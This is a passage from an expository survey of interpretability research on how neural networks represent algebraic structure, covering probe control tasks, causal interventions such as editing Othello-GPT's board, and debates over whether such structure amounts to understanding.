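A probe is itself a trained classifier, so it may learn a property from its own training examples instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

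| Probe and vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, untrained layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, ELMo's second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer, ELMo's first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improved its accuracy on real labels but made it much better at memorising random ones. A probe on the untrained layer was almost as accurate as one on ELMo's second layer. Hewitt and Liang argue that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on recognising individual words, which is harder to do from the second layer.

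Predicting membership in a random subset of a group is a control task, because each element gets a fixed, arbitrary label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation, so the task may not resemble the real one. The objection also applies to subgroups, since a subgroup differs from a random subset in being regular as well as in being a group, and comparing the two doesn't show which difference helps the probe.

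*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but researchers now often design controls to test for the particular shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than this control.

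*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple test of whether training put the information there. Apply the same probe to B networks with random weights, count the number m that score at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05. The paper used 100 random copies of the language model BERT to test probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than on the random copies at any layer. Kvinge and colleagues tracked their probes' performance during training, which offers a rough version of this comparison because the earliest networks had learned very little.

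*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property can't be read linearly at the chosen point in the network. The failure is stronger evidence that the property is missing when the network's answers also lack that information.

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, for example, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to output the running product of up to 100 group elements. One was trained on A₄, the group of 12 even permutations of four objects, which divides into three cosets of four. The coset of a product doesn't depend on the order of the factors. From the 17th element onwards, the transformer's answer was in the right coset 99.96% of the time but was the right permutation only 24.98% of the time, almost exactly one in four. Linear probes could read the coset from its hidden vectors but could distinguish the coset's four members only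 slightly better than chance. By contrast, the trained networks in Kvinge and colleagues' tests of the identity mostly gave the right answers for familiar elements.

Zhang and Li also altered the internal state of recurrent networks, which read one element at a time and carry a vector forward. In networks that were tracking cosets of a three-element subgroup of A₅, they copied the vector's components along three to seven directions from one sequence into another. For the next 50 elements, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the first sequence's coset, updated by the second sequence's inputs. The networks therefore used the coset information, which a probe alone could not have shown.

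### Reading the same activations in the wrong basis

Fourier analysis does not use a trained probe, but listing the elements in the wrong order can hide a clear pattern, as Nguyen's results on modular multiplication showed. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, used this effect as a control by analyzing the same activations with the elements listed in several orders.

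For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer, then found which irreducible representation best described these averages. The score measures how far the units agree:

score = (q − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R)

Here q is the share of units that have the most common representation, and R is the number of possible representations, counting each pair of complex conjugates as one. For multiplication modulo 97, R is 48, so if 60% of the units have the same representation, the score is 0.59.

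Sivasankar trained 60 transformers to multiply modulo 59, 97 or 113. In all 60, the score reached 0.5 earlier when the answers were sorted by discrete logarithm than when they were in ordinary or random order. This was true of 59 of the 60 networks when the score had to stay above 0.5 for 500 training steps.

The threshold gave the discrete-logarithm order an unfair advantage, because even untrained networks scored higher in that order. Modulo 97, the top 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.24 in discrete-logarithm order and above 0.05 in ordinary order. Sivasankar therefore repeated the comparison, requiring both orders to rise by the same amount above their untrained levels. The discrete-logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of the 20 networks for each modulus.

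The same method can treat a non-commutative group as if it were a different group. Sivasankar listed the 120 permutations of S₅ and treated their positions in the list as hours on a 120-hour clock. The score based on the representations of S₅ reached the threshold before the clock score in 19 of 20 networks and after it in none. When the permutations were listed in random order, the S₅ score came first in all 20. These results largely held in the equal-rise comparison, but for the smallest rises the S₅ score's advantage over the clock score from the original list was not significant.

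The result did not hold for D₁₆, the symmetries of a regular 16-sided polygon. This may be partly because about half of the variation in the D₁₆ networks' averaged activations belonged to one-dimensional representations, which the score ignores for non-commutative groups.

A wrong basis can still partly match a group's structure. To check this, Sivasankar built artificial layers in which every unit used the same representation, so they scored 1 in the group's own basis. The D₁₆ layers still scored between 0.61 and 0.67 when the group's elements were treated as positions on a clock, in dataset order, because the dataset listed all the rotations first. Many layers for commutative groups scored 1. Only the S₅ layers scored below 0.3, so this order was really a wrong basis only for S₅.

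This control tests whether a pattern is specific to the group's structure or appears however the elements are arranged. Random labels and untrained networks can't show this. The control works best during training, because by the end most units had nearly identical averages, and even random orders gave average scores between 0.47 and 0.63. Sivasankar didn't alter the activations, and withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version, that this kind of agreement between units causes grokking.

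A similar control for the Lagrangian model could pair each fermion with one that has the opposite handedness and the conjugate SU(3) label but an arbitrary hypercharge. If the offsets between these false conjugates lined up as well as those between real conjugates, the axis that Koay and colleagues found would not be specific to conjugation.

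## Can a model compute with algebraic structure that its embeddings do not show, and the reverse?

A network that does modular addition can store a circular arrangement of the numbers in its embedding table because each token always stands for the same number. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility in *In-Context Algebra* by changing what the tokens mean from one input to the next.

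### Tokens with no fixed meaning

Each input is a sequence of products from one or more small groups, written with 16 letters. Each sequence assigns the letters to group elements at random, so d may be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in the next. The embedding of d is the same in both, so it can't encode which element d stands for. The model has to infer that from the other products in the sequence.

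Todd and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and the symmetry groups of the triangle, square and pentagon. They tested it on products that appeared nowhere else in the sequence, in either order, so it couldn't copy the answer. It reached 99.4% accuracy, and did about as well on the three eight-element groups that were not in its training data.

They then wrote test sequences to suit five possible methods. These are the results for finding dh in sequences of 50 products (the examples are invented):

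| Method | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same product | dh = w appears earlier | 100.0% |
| Copy the reversed product | hd = w appears earlier | 98.0% |
| Recognise the identity | kh = k shows that h is the identity, so dh = d | 99.0% |
| Eliminate wrong answers | See below | 97.0% |
| Use associativity | h = tq, dt = r and rq = w, so dh = d(tq) = (dt)q = w | 60.2% |

In an example of elimination, q, d, h and w stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock. The model's input doesn't include this assignment, but it does contain dd = h, dw = q and wh = d. These products show that the four letters belong to the same group, so dh must be one of them. Multiplying d by different elements gives different results, so dh can't be h or q, which are already dd and dw. Multiplying different elements by h also gives different results, so dh can't be d, which is already wh. Therefore dh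 is w.

This is the reasoning used to solve a sudoku puzzle. It doesn't need associativity, so it also works for quasigroups, in which every element appears once in each row and column of the multiplication table but multiplication needn't be associative. The model's accuracy on unseen quasigroup products was at most 50%, but it rose to as much as 100% when elimination left only one answer. The model also did well on a semigroup, where multiplication is associative but needn't allow elimination. The five methods don't explain that result as easily.

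### Finding the mechanisms

Todd and colleagues altered the model's internal vectors to check that it uses these methods. They first looked at the output of the last attention layer at the equals sign. The direction of greatest variation in these vectors separated products that include the identity from all others, regardless of the letters or the group.

Todd and colleagues added a multiple of this direction to the vectors for 5,000 products without the identity. The model then answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, as if one of them were the identity. It gave both letters nearly equal scores, because a separate mechanism normally suppresses the identity. When they also inserted a false product implying that the left letter was the identity, the model chose the right letter 96.1% of the time. When the false product implied that the right letter was the identity,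 the model chose the left letter 79.6% of the time.

Kvinge and colleagues found no sign of a separate identity rule in networks whose tokens had fixed meanings. The rule is much more useful here, where it can be used to solve 28.7% of the products that the model can't copy.

The model uses commutativity more crudely. A single attention head does most of the copying, for both the same product and the reversed one, and it copies the answer to hd as the answer to dh whether or not the group is commutative. In the symmetry groups of polygons, where order matters, the letter this head favoured after finding a reversed product was correct only 32.5% of the time.

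For elimination, Todd and colleagues trained a procedure to find 16 dimensions that encode the set of possible letters. Copying these dimensions from one sequence to another produced the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the identity result, because they chose the 16 dimensions to produce those answers but found the identity direction without looking at its effect on the output.

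The model therefore has clear algebraic structure in its later vectors but none in its embedding table. Koay and colleagues analysed encoder outputs, so their method could in principle detect such structure.

### One table for input and output

In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026) gave every element a fixed token, but the structure they were looking for still didn't develop in their transformer's embedding table. One of their main tasks was to multiply complex numbers modulo 7, which have the form a + bi, where a and b run from 0 to 6 and i² = −1. For example, (2 + i)(2 + i) = 4 + 4i − 1 = 3 + 4i. There are 49 numbers and 2,401 products.

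They tested whether the vector for a product uv can be predicted from the vectors for u and v with a formula of this kind:

predicted fₖ(uv) = Σᵢⱼ Wₖᵢⱼ fᵢ(u) fⱼ(v)

Here fᵢ(u) is the i-th coordinate of the vector for u, and the weights W are the same for every product. They first compressed the vectors to fewer dimensions, because with enough weights the formula could fit almost anything. They then chose the weights that fitted best and calculated the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

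The similarity was low at first and rose sharply when the network grokked. But it hardly changed in the transformer's embedding table as test accuracy rose. Notsawo and colleagues believe this is because the transformer used the same table for its inputs and outputs, so each vector had to both represent a number in the question and score it as an answer. They leave this explanation to future work.

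A shared table can have this structure, so sharing a table can't be the whole explanation. The addition formulas for angles on a clock have exactly the form of their test, and the same circle can both represent the inputs and score the answers.

Notsawo and colleagues also point out that their table may contain some other structure. One could look for it by sorting the numbers as Nguyen did for ordinary multiplication. No square equals −1 modulo 7, so every non-zero number in this system has an inverse, and all 48 of them are powers of 2 + i. They can therefore be sorted by their exponents, which add modulo 48 when the numbers are multiplied. Fourier analysis in that order would show whether the table contains circles.

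### A group with three letters

An embedding table can also be too small to hold the structure. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on the infinite group of symmetries produced by combining reflections in the three sides of an equilateral triangle. The model's vocabulary consists of these reflections, a₁, a₂ and a₃, and a padding token, so its embedding table has only four rows.

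Different words in these letters can stand for the same symmetry, because doing a reflection twice cancels it and a₁a₂a₁ = a₂a₁a₂, with the same rule for the other pairs. The model had to find a symmetry's descent sets. The left descent set contains every letter that can begin a shortest word for the symmetry, and the right descent set contains every letter that can end one. For a₁a₂a₁, both sets are {a₁, a₂}.

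In the main experiment, Grigsby and colleagues wrote each symmetry in normal form, the alphabetically first of its shortest words. Over four runs with words of up to 36 letters, test accuracy averaged 100% for left descent sets and 99.96% for right ones.

They then looked at which letters the model attended to from the end of the word. For right descent sets, the letters that mattered most were an even number of places from the end. This suggested a proposition about any shortest word with n letters, where n is at least 2:

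- The right descent set contains the last letter and no letters other than the last two.
- It contains the second-last letter exactly when two letters that are two places apart are the same, and their positions are odd if n is odd or even if n is even.

| Word | Letters to compare | Right descent set |
|---|---|---|
| a₁a₂a₃ | 1st and 3rd differ | {a₃} |
| a₁a₂a₃a₂ | 2nd and 4th match | {a₂, a₃} |
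| a₁a₂a₃a₂a₁ | 1st and 3rd differ, 3rd and 5th differ | {a₁} |

The last word also has matching 2nd and 4th letters, but they don't count because the word has an odd number of letters.

For left descent sets, 44% to 51% of the attention went to the first six letters, compared with 17% if it had been spread evenly. This suggested a second proposition, that the first six letters of a symmetry's normal form determine its left descent set. Grigsby and colleagues proved both propositions without help from the model. They think experts probably know the results already, but found no published statement of them.

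They also trained the model with some letters hidden. Accuracy on left descent sets stayed near 100% when only the first five letters were visible, but test accuracy fell below 70% when those five were hidden. Because they hid the letters during training, these results show which letters contain the information, but not which ones the original model used.

The second proposition also shows how little the model needed to learn for left descent sets. Only 63 symmetries have normal forms of one to six letters, so a look-up table of 63 beginnings and their answers is enough for words of any length. In one run, the training data included all 63, and the model was right on every longer word it hadn't seen, as the table would have been.

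The parity pattern for right descent sets can't come from the letters' embeddings, which are the same at odd and even positions. It must depend on the separate vectors the model learned for positions. Grigsby and colleagues didn't report analyzing those vectors, but it would be easy to check them for a pattern that alternates between odd and even positions.

### Information that a model does not use

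Information can also be easy to read from a model's vectors without affecting its answers. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that solves sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles, and used linear probes to read many properties of the puzzles from its vectors. Removing the directions that the probes had found made little difference, or no more than removing random directions did.

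A model can use information that probes mostly fail to find in its vectors, and it can also leave unused information that probes read easily. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes could recover little about the count, yet replacing the vectors did change the answer.

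The result can also vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) could read a word's category from all four language models it tested, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions it found only weakly influenced the model's predictions.

The simplest way to test whether a model uses a direction is to erase it. If d is a vector of length 1 along that direction, this replaces an internal vector x with

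x′ = x − (x · d)d

If the answers stay the same after the edit, the model may not use the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere. If they get worse, the edit may have removed something the model needs or produced a vector unlike any it normally handles. Changing the information to a different value and predicting the new answer is more informative.

### Editing a game board

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board and flip their opponent's discs. The model saw only lists of moves, with one token for each square. A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the model's vectors with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network.

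To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its vectors until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that can occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that can't. The drop on impossible boards shows that the model hadn't just memorised which moves go with familiar boards.

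They had to edit several consecutive layers, because if they edited only one, later layers could restore the original board from unedited vectors.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had read the board poorly because they were trained on the wrong labels. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was right about 75% of the time, while one for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99.6%. They could then edit the model's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction to the vectors. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

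*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that other researchers describe the model as first updating its internal board and then using it to find legal moves. This explanation can't be complete, because Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the board still worked in those positions, so the model seems to use the board along with some other method.

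### Testing the conjugation axis

Nobody has published an experiment like this on the conjugation axis in BART-L, the Lagrangian model, although the released model would be enough to run one.

Conjugating a field in the input leaves the allowed terms the same and only moves DAGGER, the token Koay and colleagues use to mark the conjugated copy. If the input is the scalar (**3**, **2**, −1/3), DAGGER belongs on (**3̄**, **2**, +1/3), and if the input is the conjugate, it belongs on (**3**, **2**, −1/3).

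The edit should be a reflection, because a field and its conjugate have to move in opposite directions. If d is a vector of length 1 along the axis and m is the average vector of all fields and their conjugates, the edit is

x′ = x − 2[(x − m) · d]d

This edit moves a field that is five units from the middle to five units on the other side. The axis should be measured on fields other than the one being tested, so that the edit contains no information about that field's conjugate.

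The published axis is for the start token only, and the decoder could read the field's labels from the other tokens, so it would make sense to proceed in steps:

1. Replace the start token's whole vector with the one from the conjugate's input. If DAGGER doesn't move, the decoder isn't relying on that vector, at least while the others are available.
2. Reflect the start token's vector along the axis and leave everything else unchanged.
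3. Reflect the vectors for all the field's tokens, using an axis measured separately at each position. The scalar above suits this step because its spelling and its conjugate's both have twelve tokens.

The decoder gets all its information about the input from these vectors, so no later encoder layer can undo the edit, as later layers did in Othello-GPT.

A control would move the vectors the same distance in a random direction perpendicular to the axis, which should leave DAGGER where it was. Erasing the axis would put each field's vector halfway between its original position and that of its conjugate. If the decoder depends on the axis, it should then still write the right terms but no longer reliably mark the right copy.

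A harder test would use three fields from the Standard Model: the left-handed quark, the Higgs field and the right-handed up quark. The input has only one start token for all three, so the edit would have to change the vectors for the tokens that spell the up quark. The allowed terms include the up quark's Yukawa term and its Hermitian conjugate. Changing only some of the up quark's labels makes both terms forbidden, but changing all of them makes both allowed again:

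| Labels changed | Up quark becomes | Yukawa terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right-handed (**3**, **1**, +4/3) | Allowed |
| SU(3) | Right-handed (**3̄**, **1**, +4/3) | Forbidden |
| Handedness | Left-handed (**3**, **1**, +4/3) | Forbidden |
| Hypercharge | Right-handed (**3**, **1**, −4/3) | Forbidden |
| SU(3) and handedness | Left-handed (**3̄**, **1**, +4/3) | Forbidden |
| All three | Left-handed (**3̄**, **1**, −4/3) | Allowed, with DAGGER moved |

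The model would first have to get all six cases right when given them as ordinary inputs. If an edit along the axis then produced the last row, this would be strong evidence that the model uses the axis for conjugation.

The published measurements suggest that it would produce the row above instead, because SU(3) and handedness account for most of the axis. The hypercharge would probably stay the same, and the Yukawa terms would disappear. The next step would then be to edit the vectors with a fitted reflection that reverses many directions at once. If that restored the Yukawa terms for hypercharges left out of the fitting, the model would have a usable form of conjugation that a single axis can't capture.

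## When would such structure count as understanding the algebra?

If an edit along the conjugation axis moved DAGGER exactly as predicted, we would know that BART-L uses the axis. People could still disagree about whether it understands conjugation, because a model can pass one test of understanding and fail another. Some researchers look at the mechanism inside the model, while others look at how it handles new tasks or how consistently it applies a concept.

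It helps to have a second model to compare with BART-L, preferably one that generalised much better.

### From 10 objects to 25

In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) trained a small transformer to work out permutations of 25 objects. Its input is a sequence of 24 swaps, each with its own token, and its output is the final arrangement.

No training sequence moved more than 10 of the 25 objects, but the model was right nearly 100% of the time on sequences that could move all 25. Permutations that move at most 10 objects make up less than a trillionth of the total, so most of the test cases can't have appeared in training.

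All the symbols had appeared in training, though. Petschack and colleagues chose the 10 objects for each training sequence at random from all 25, so every swap had appeared too. There are about 3.3 million ways to choose 10 objects, and the dataset had eight million sequences. With only two or three examples per choice, the model is unlikely to have learned a separate routine for each choice.

The larger problem is also easier in one respect. To find where an object ends up, we can follow it through the sequence and ignore every swap that doesn't move it. In 24 random swaps, each object moves about four times on average if there are 10 objects, and less than twice if there are 25. If the test sequences were random in this way, the model had to track more objects but through fewer moves each. A sequence in which all 24 swaps move the same object would be a harder test.

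A second experiment allowed only swaps of neighbouring places and went from 10 objects to 16. When each training sequence stayed within one block of neighbouring places, the model generalised poorly. Petschack and colleagues suspect that it learned the smaller group and just located the block. When they instead spread each sequence over several blocks of different sizes, accuracy on the larger group rose to nearly 100%.

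### Understanding as a compact mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades of understanding by what a model connects:

| Grade | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
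| State of the world | Facts about a situation | Othello-GPT's internal board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | The circuit for addition modulo 113 |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" counts a direction as a concept only if it responds to the right things and the model also uses it. When researchers greatly amplified the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude described itself as the bridge.

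Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the highest grade of understanding is the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which replaced memorised sums with one general procedure. They argue that this meets the usual philosophical conditions for explanatory understanding: the trigonometric identities behind the procedure are true, they unify many separate facts, and they give correct answers to new sums. This view also explains why a printed table of the same sums does not count as having any understanding.

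But a pocket calculator also uses a compact general procedure, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its procedure, while engineers built the calculator's procedure into it. Understanding would then depend partly on how a system got its procedure. If an engineer set a second network's weights by hand to exactly the values the first had learned, only the first would understand addition.

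A trained circuit is also fixed. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding and contrast it with fluid understanding, which means working out a new rule when a new problem requires it. They count both as understanding. The transformer that Todd and colleagues trained on letters with changing meanings is in between, since it works out what the letters stand for in each sequence but uses methods it learned in training.

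The question is harder for large language models because they run many mechanisms at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines a rough estimate of the total with separate calculations of its last digits. Sometimes a poor mechanism overrides a good one. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but a model may still reject a valid argument because its premises are implausible. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think finding a good circuit isn't enough reason to trust a large model's answers. They acknowledge that people also use shortcuts, but argue that people can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

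By this standard, nobody has shown that the permutation model has principled understanding, because nobody has worked out its mechanism. Petschack and colleagues leave open whether it found a general algorithm. They did find that the model learned matching embeddings for the tokens "swap i and j" and "swap j and i", which mean the same thing but started as unrelated symbols. If the model uses this match, it is a modest example of conceptual understanding.

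BART-L's conjugation axis could also count as conceptual understanding, at least for fermions, if an intervention showed that the model uses it. Principled understanding of hypercharge would require a general way to add charges. The model's failures with unreduced fractions suggest that it memorised combinations instead.

### Understanding as the ability to extend a rule

Kepler could predict the positions of planets very accurately, but Newton's laws also explained forces and motions that Kepler's did not cover. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use this history to motivate a different test. They give a trained model a few examples of a new task and see how it fills in the rest. A model that has learned Newton's laws should easily learn to predict other quantities that follow from them.

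They prefer this test to probing a model's vectors because a probe may find several structures without showing which one the model uses. The test also doesn't depend on how the model stores the information.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its input was a list of positions, and it learned to predict the next ones almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

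F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The transformer's predictions for our own solar system were poor, even after it had seen 1% of the true forces. Vafa and colleagues next fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different one for each of five samples:

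| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions recovered the law in every sample. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

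The comparison may have been unfair to the transformer, because the comparison model received the planet's mass and the transformer did not. Mass affects the force on a planet but hardly changes its path, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull and is harder to accelerate by the same factor. In principle, the transformer could have inferred the mass from the sun's slight wobble. But Vafa and colleagues rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the Earth-Sun distance, and Jupiter moves the real Sun by only about 0.005 times that distance.

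But missing masses can't explain the whole result. Even without them, a model that knew how gravity weakens with distance could have predicted how the force changes around a single orbit, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

A more basic reply is that people also fail outside familiar cases. Kepler had no law of gravitation, but it would be strange to say that he understood nothing about orbits. A model that fails this test hasn't learned the particular theory the researchers had in mind, but it may have learned something narrower.

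The results for Othello support this. Vafa and colleagues gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on a few examples. A model that organises games by their boards should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and should not consistently match labels for different boards. On both measures, 1 is a perfect score:

| Transformer | Same board, same label | Tells different boards apart |
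|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Not trained on Othello games | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Learning to predict moves gave the transformer no advantage on this task. Yet other researchers had changed the predictions of similar models by editing their internal boards. The two findings are compatible, because a model can use its board to find legal moves without using it to learn something else. Vafa and colleagues also found that models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both boards allowed the same next moves. A model doesn't need to tell such boards apart to predict legal moves.

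The permutation model's success with 25 objects is impressive, but the task is still the one it was trained on. In a similar test, researchers could teach the model, from a few examples, to report how many objects a sequence leaves in place. If it understands the algebra, it should then give the same answer for any two sequences that produce the same permutation.

For BART-L, the equivalent would be two lists of fields that describe the same theory but differ in their order or in having one field replaced by its conjugate. After fine-tuning on some new property of theories, the model should give both lists the same answer. It might well fail, since even the Lagrangians it writes depend on the order of the fields.

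### Understanding as coherent use

We usually trust a short exam to show whether a person understands something. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will probably make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A correct definition is therefore good evidence that the person can also use the concept.

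A language model may explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were only façades.

They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. These are their error rates on concepts they had defined correctly:

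| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | About 28%, where guessing would give 50% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

In a separate test, each model generated an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a new query, classified it as one or the other. The two answers were inconsistent 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% of the time for o3-mini. But o3-mini was much less coherent when grading answers to questions it had written itself, with an error rate of about 33%.

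These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers are weak evidence about the best models now. The bigger weakness is that the main comparison with people is qualitative. Mancoridis and colleagues show mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but students also recite definitions that they can't apply. To show that models differ from people, we would need to know how often people who give a correct definition fail the same tasks.

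We can check whether each model's answers are consistent with each other, even though neither the permutation model nor BART-L can define anything. For example, we could give the permutation model 12 swaps followed by the same 12 in reverse order, which should put every object back where it started. The model would probably get this right, given its accuracy on other sequences.

In a Lagrangian, every Yukawa term must come with its Hermitian conjugate. We could count how often BART-L writes one without the other, even without knowing the correct Lagrangian. This count would be particularly informative for the Standard Model, where BART-L usually leaves out four of the six Yukawa terms. Omitting two complete pairs would be a more coherent mistake than omitting one term from each of several pairs.

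### Correct answers from a disordered network

A model that gives the right output for every possible input may still be badly organised internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, demonstrate this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

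The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked while a program varied the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent, the usual method, to copy the finished picture. The two skulls look the same, but the networks work very differently:

| | Picbreeder network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Left–right symmetry | Appears in early layers and persists | Appears only in the output |
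| Changing one weight | Often changes one feature, such as the width of the mouth | Distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry |

"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. The network computes the two sides of the skull image separately, although they are nearly the same, and it mixes up features that should be independent. The paper also checks other ways of combining the neurons, in case the disorder came from looking at the network in the wrong basis, and still finds it.

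Kumar and colleagues argue that even if two networks draw the same picture correctly, the difference in how they represent it matters when they have to learn something new. A network that represents symmetry once could draw a different face by changing a few weights, while one that represents each side separately would have to change both. This is plausible, but they show only what happens when weights change, not that the Picbreeder network learns new pictures faster.

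It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond single pictures. A network that only has to draw one skull gains little from representing symmetry in general, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might help. They also mention grokking as a possible remedy but point out that it depends on the right settings. Gradient descent did produce an orderly network for modular addition.

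They see signs of the same problem in language models. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets both right. That could mean it has a single method for counting, or only that its separate methods now cover more cases.

The permutation model's accuracy can't rule out such disorder, but its success with 25 objects makes it unlikely that the model has separate methods for different groups of 10 objects, because those should have failed when a sequence mixed more than 10. The model could still have a separate copy of the same method for each place in the final arrangement, since it saw all 25 places in training.

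BART-L seems to be a better example of fracture. It appears to conserve hypercharge in two ways, by pairing opposite charges and by recalling memorised combinations, though the evidence comes from its mistakes rather than its neurons. Using two methods isn't always a sign of poor understanding. A physicist would also cancel a charge against its opposite without adding up the whole term, but could fall back on addition when that didn't work.

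### What large models can do

We can learn little from BART-L's weaknesses about what the best general models can do in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it.

These problems required more than looking up an answer. One was to produce a four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra answered correctly. We expect someone who understands a method to be able to adapt it to a new case.

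Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, which extends known results with known techniques. Most agents did almost as well without the web, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. They also point out that research involves choosing good questions and turning them into calculations, which their test doesn't measure.

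The test graded only final answers, so it is evidence about behaviour, not representation. The agents could also write and run programs, and a short program can add hypercharges exactly even if the model's own vectors contain nothing like the circles found in networks trained on modular addition. Astra's score therefore doesn't support the claim that BART-L's vectors encode group theory, and a clear conjugation axis in BART-L wouldn't show how Astra represents a symmetry.
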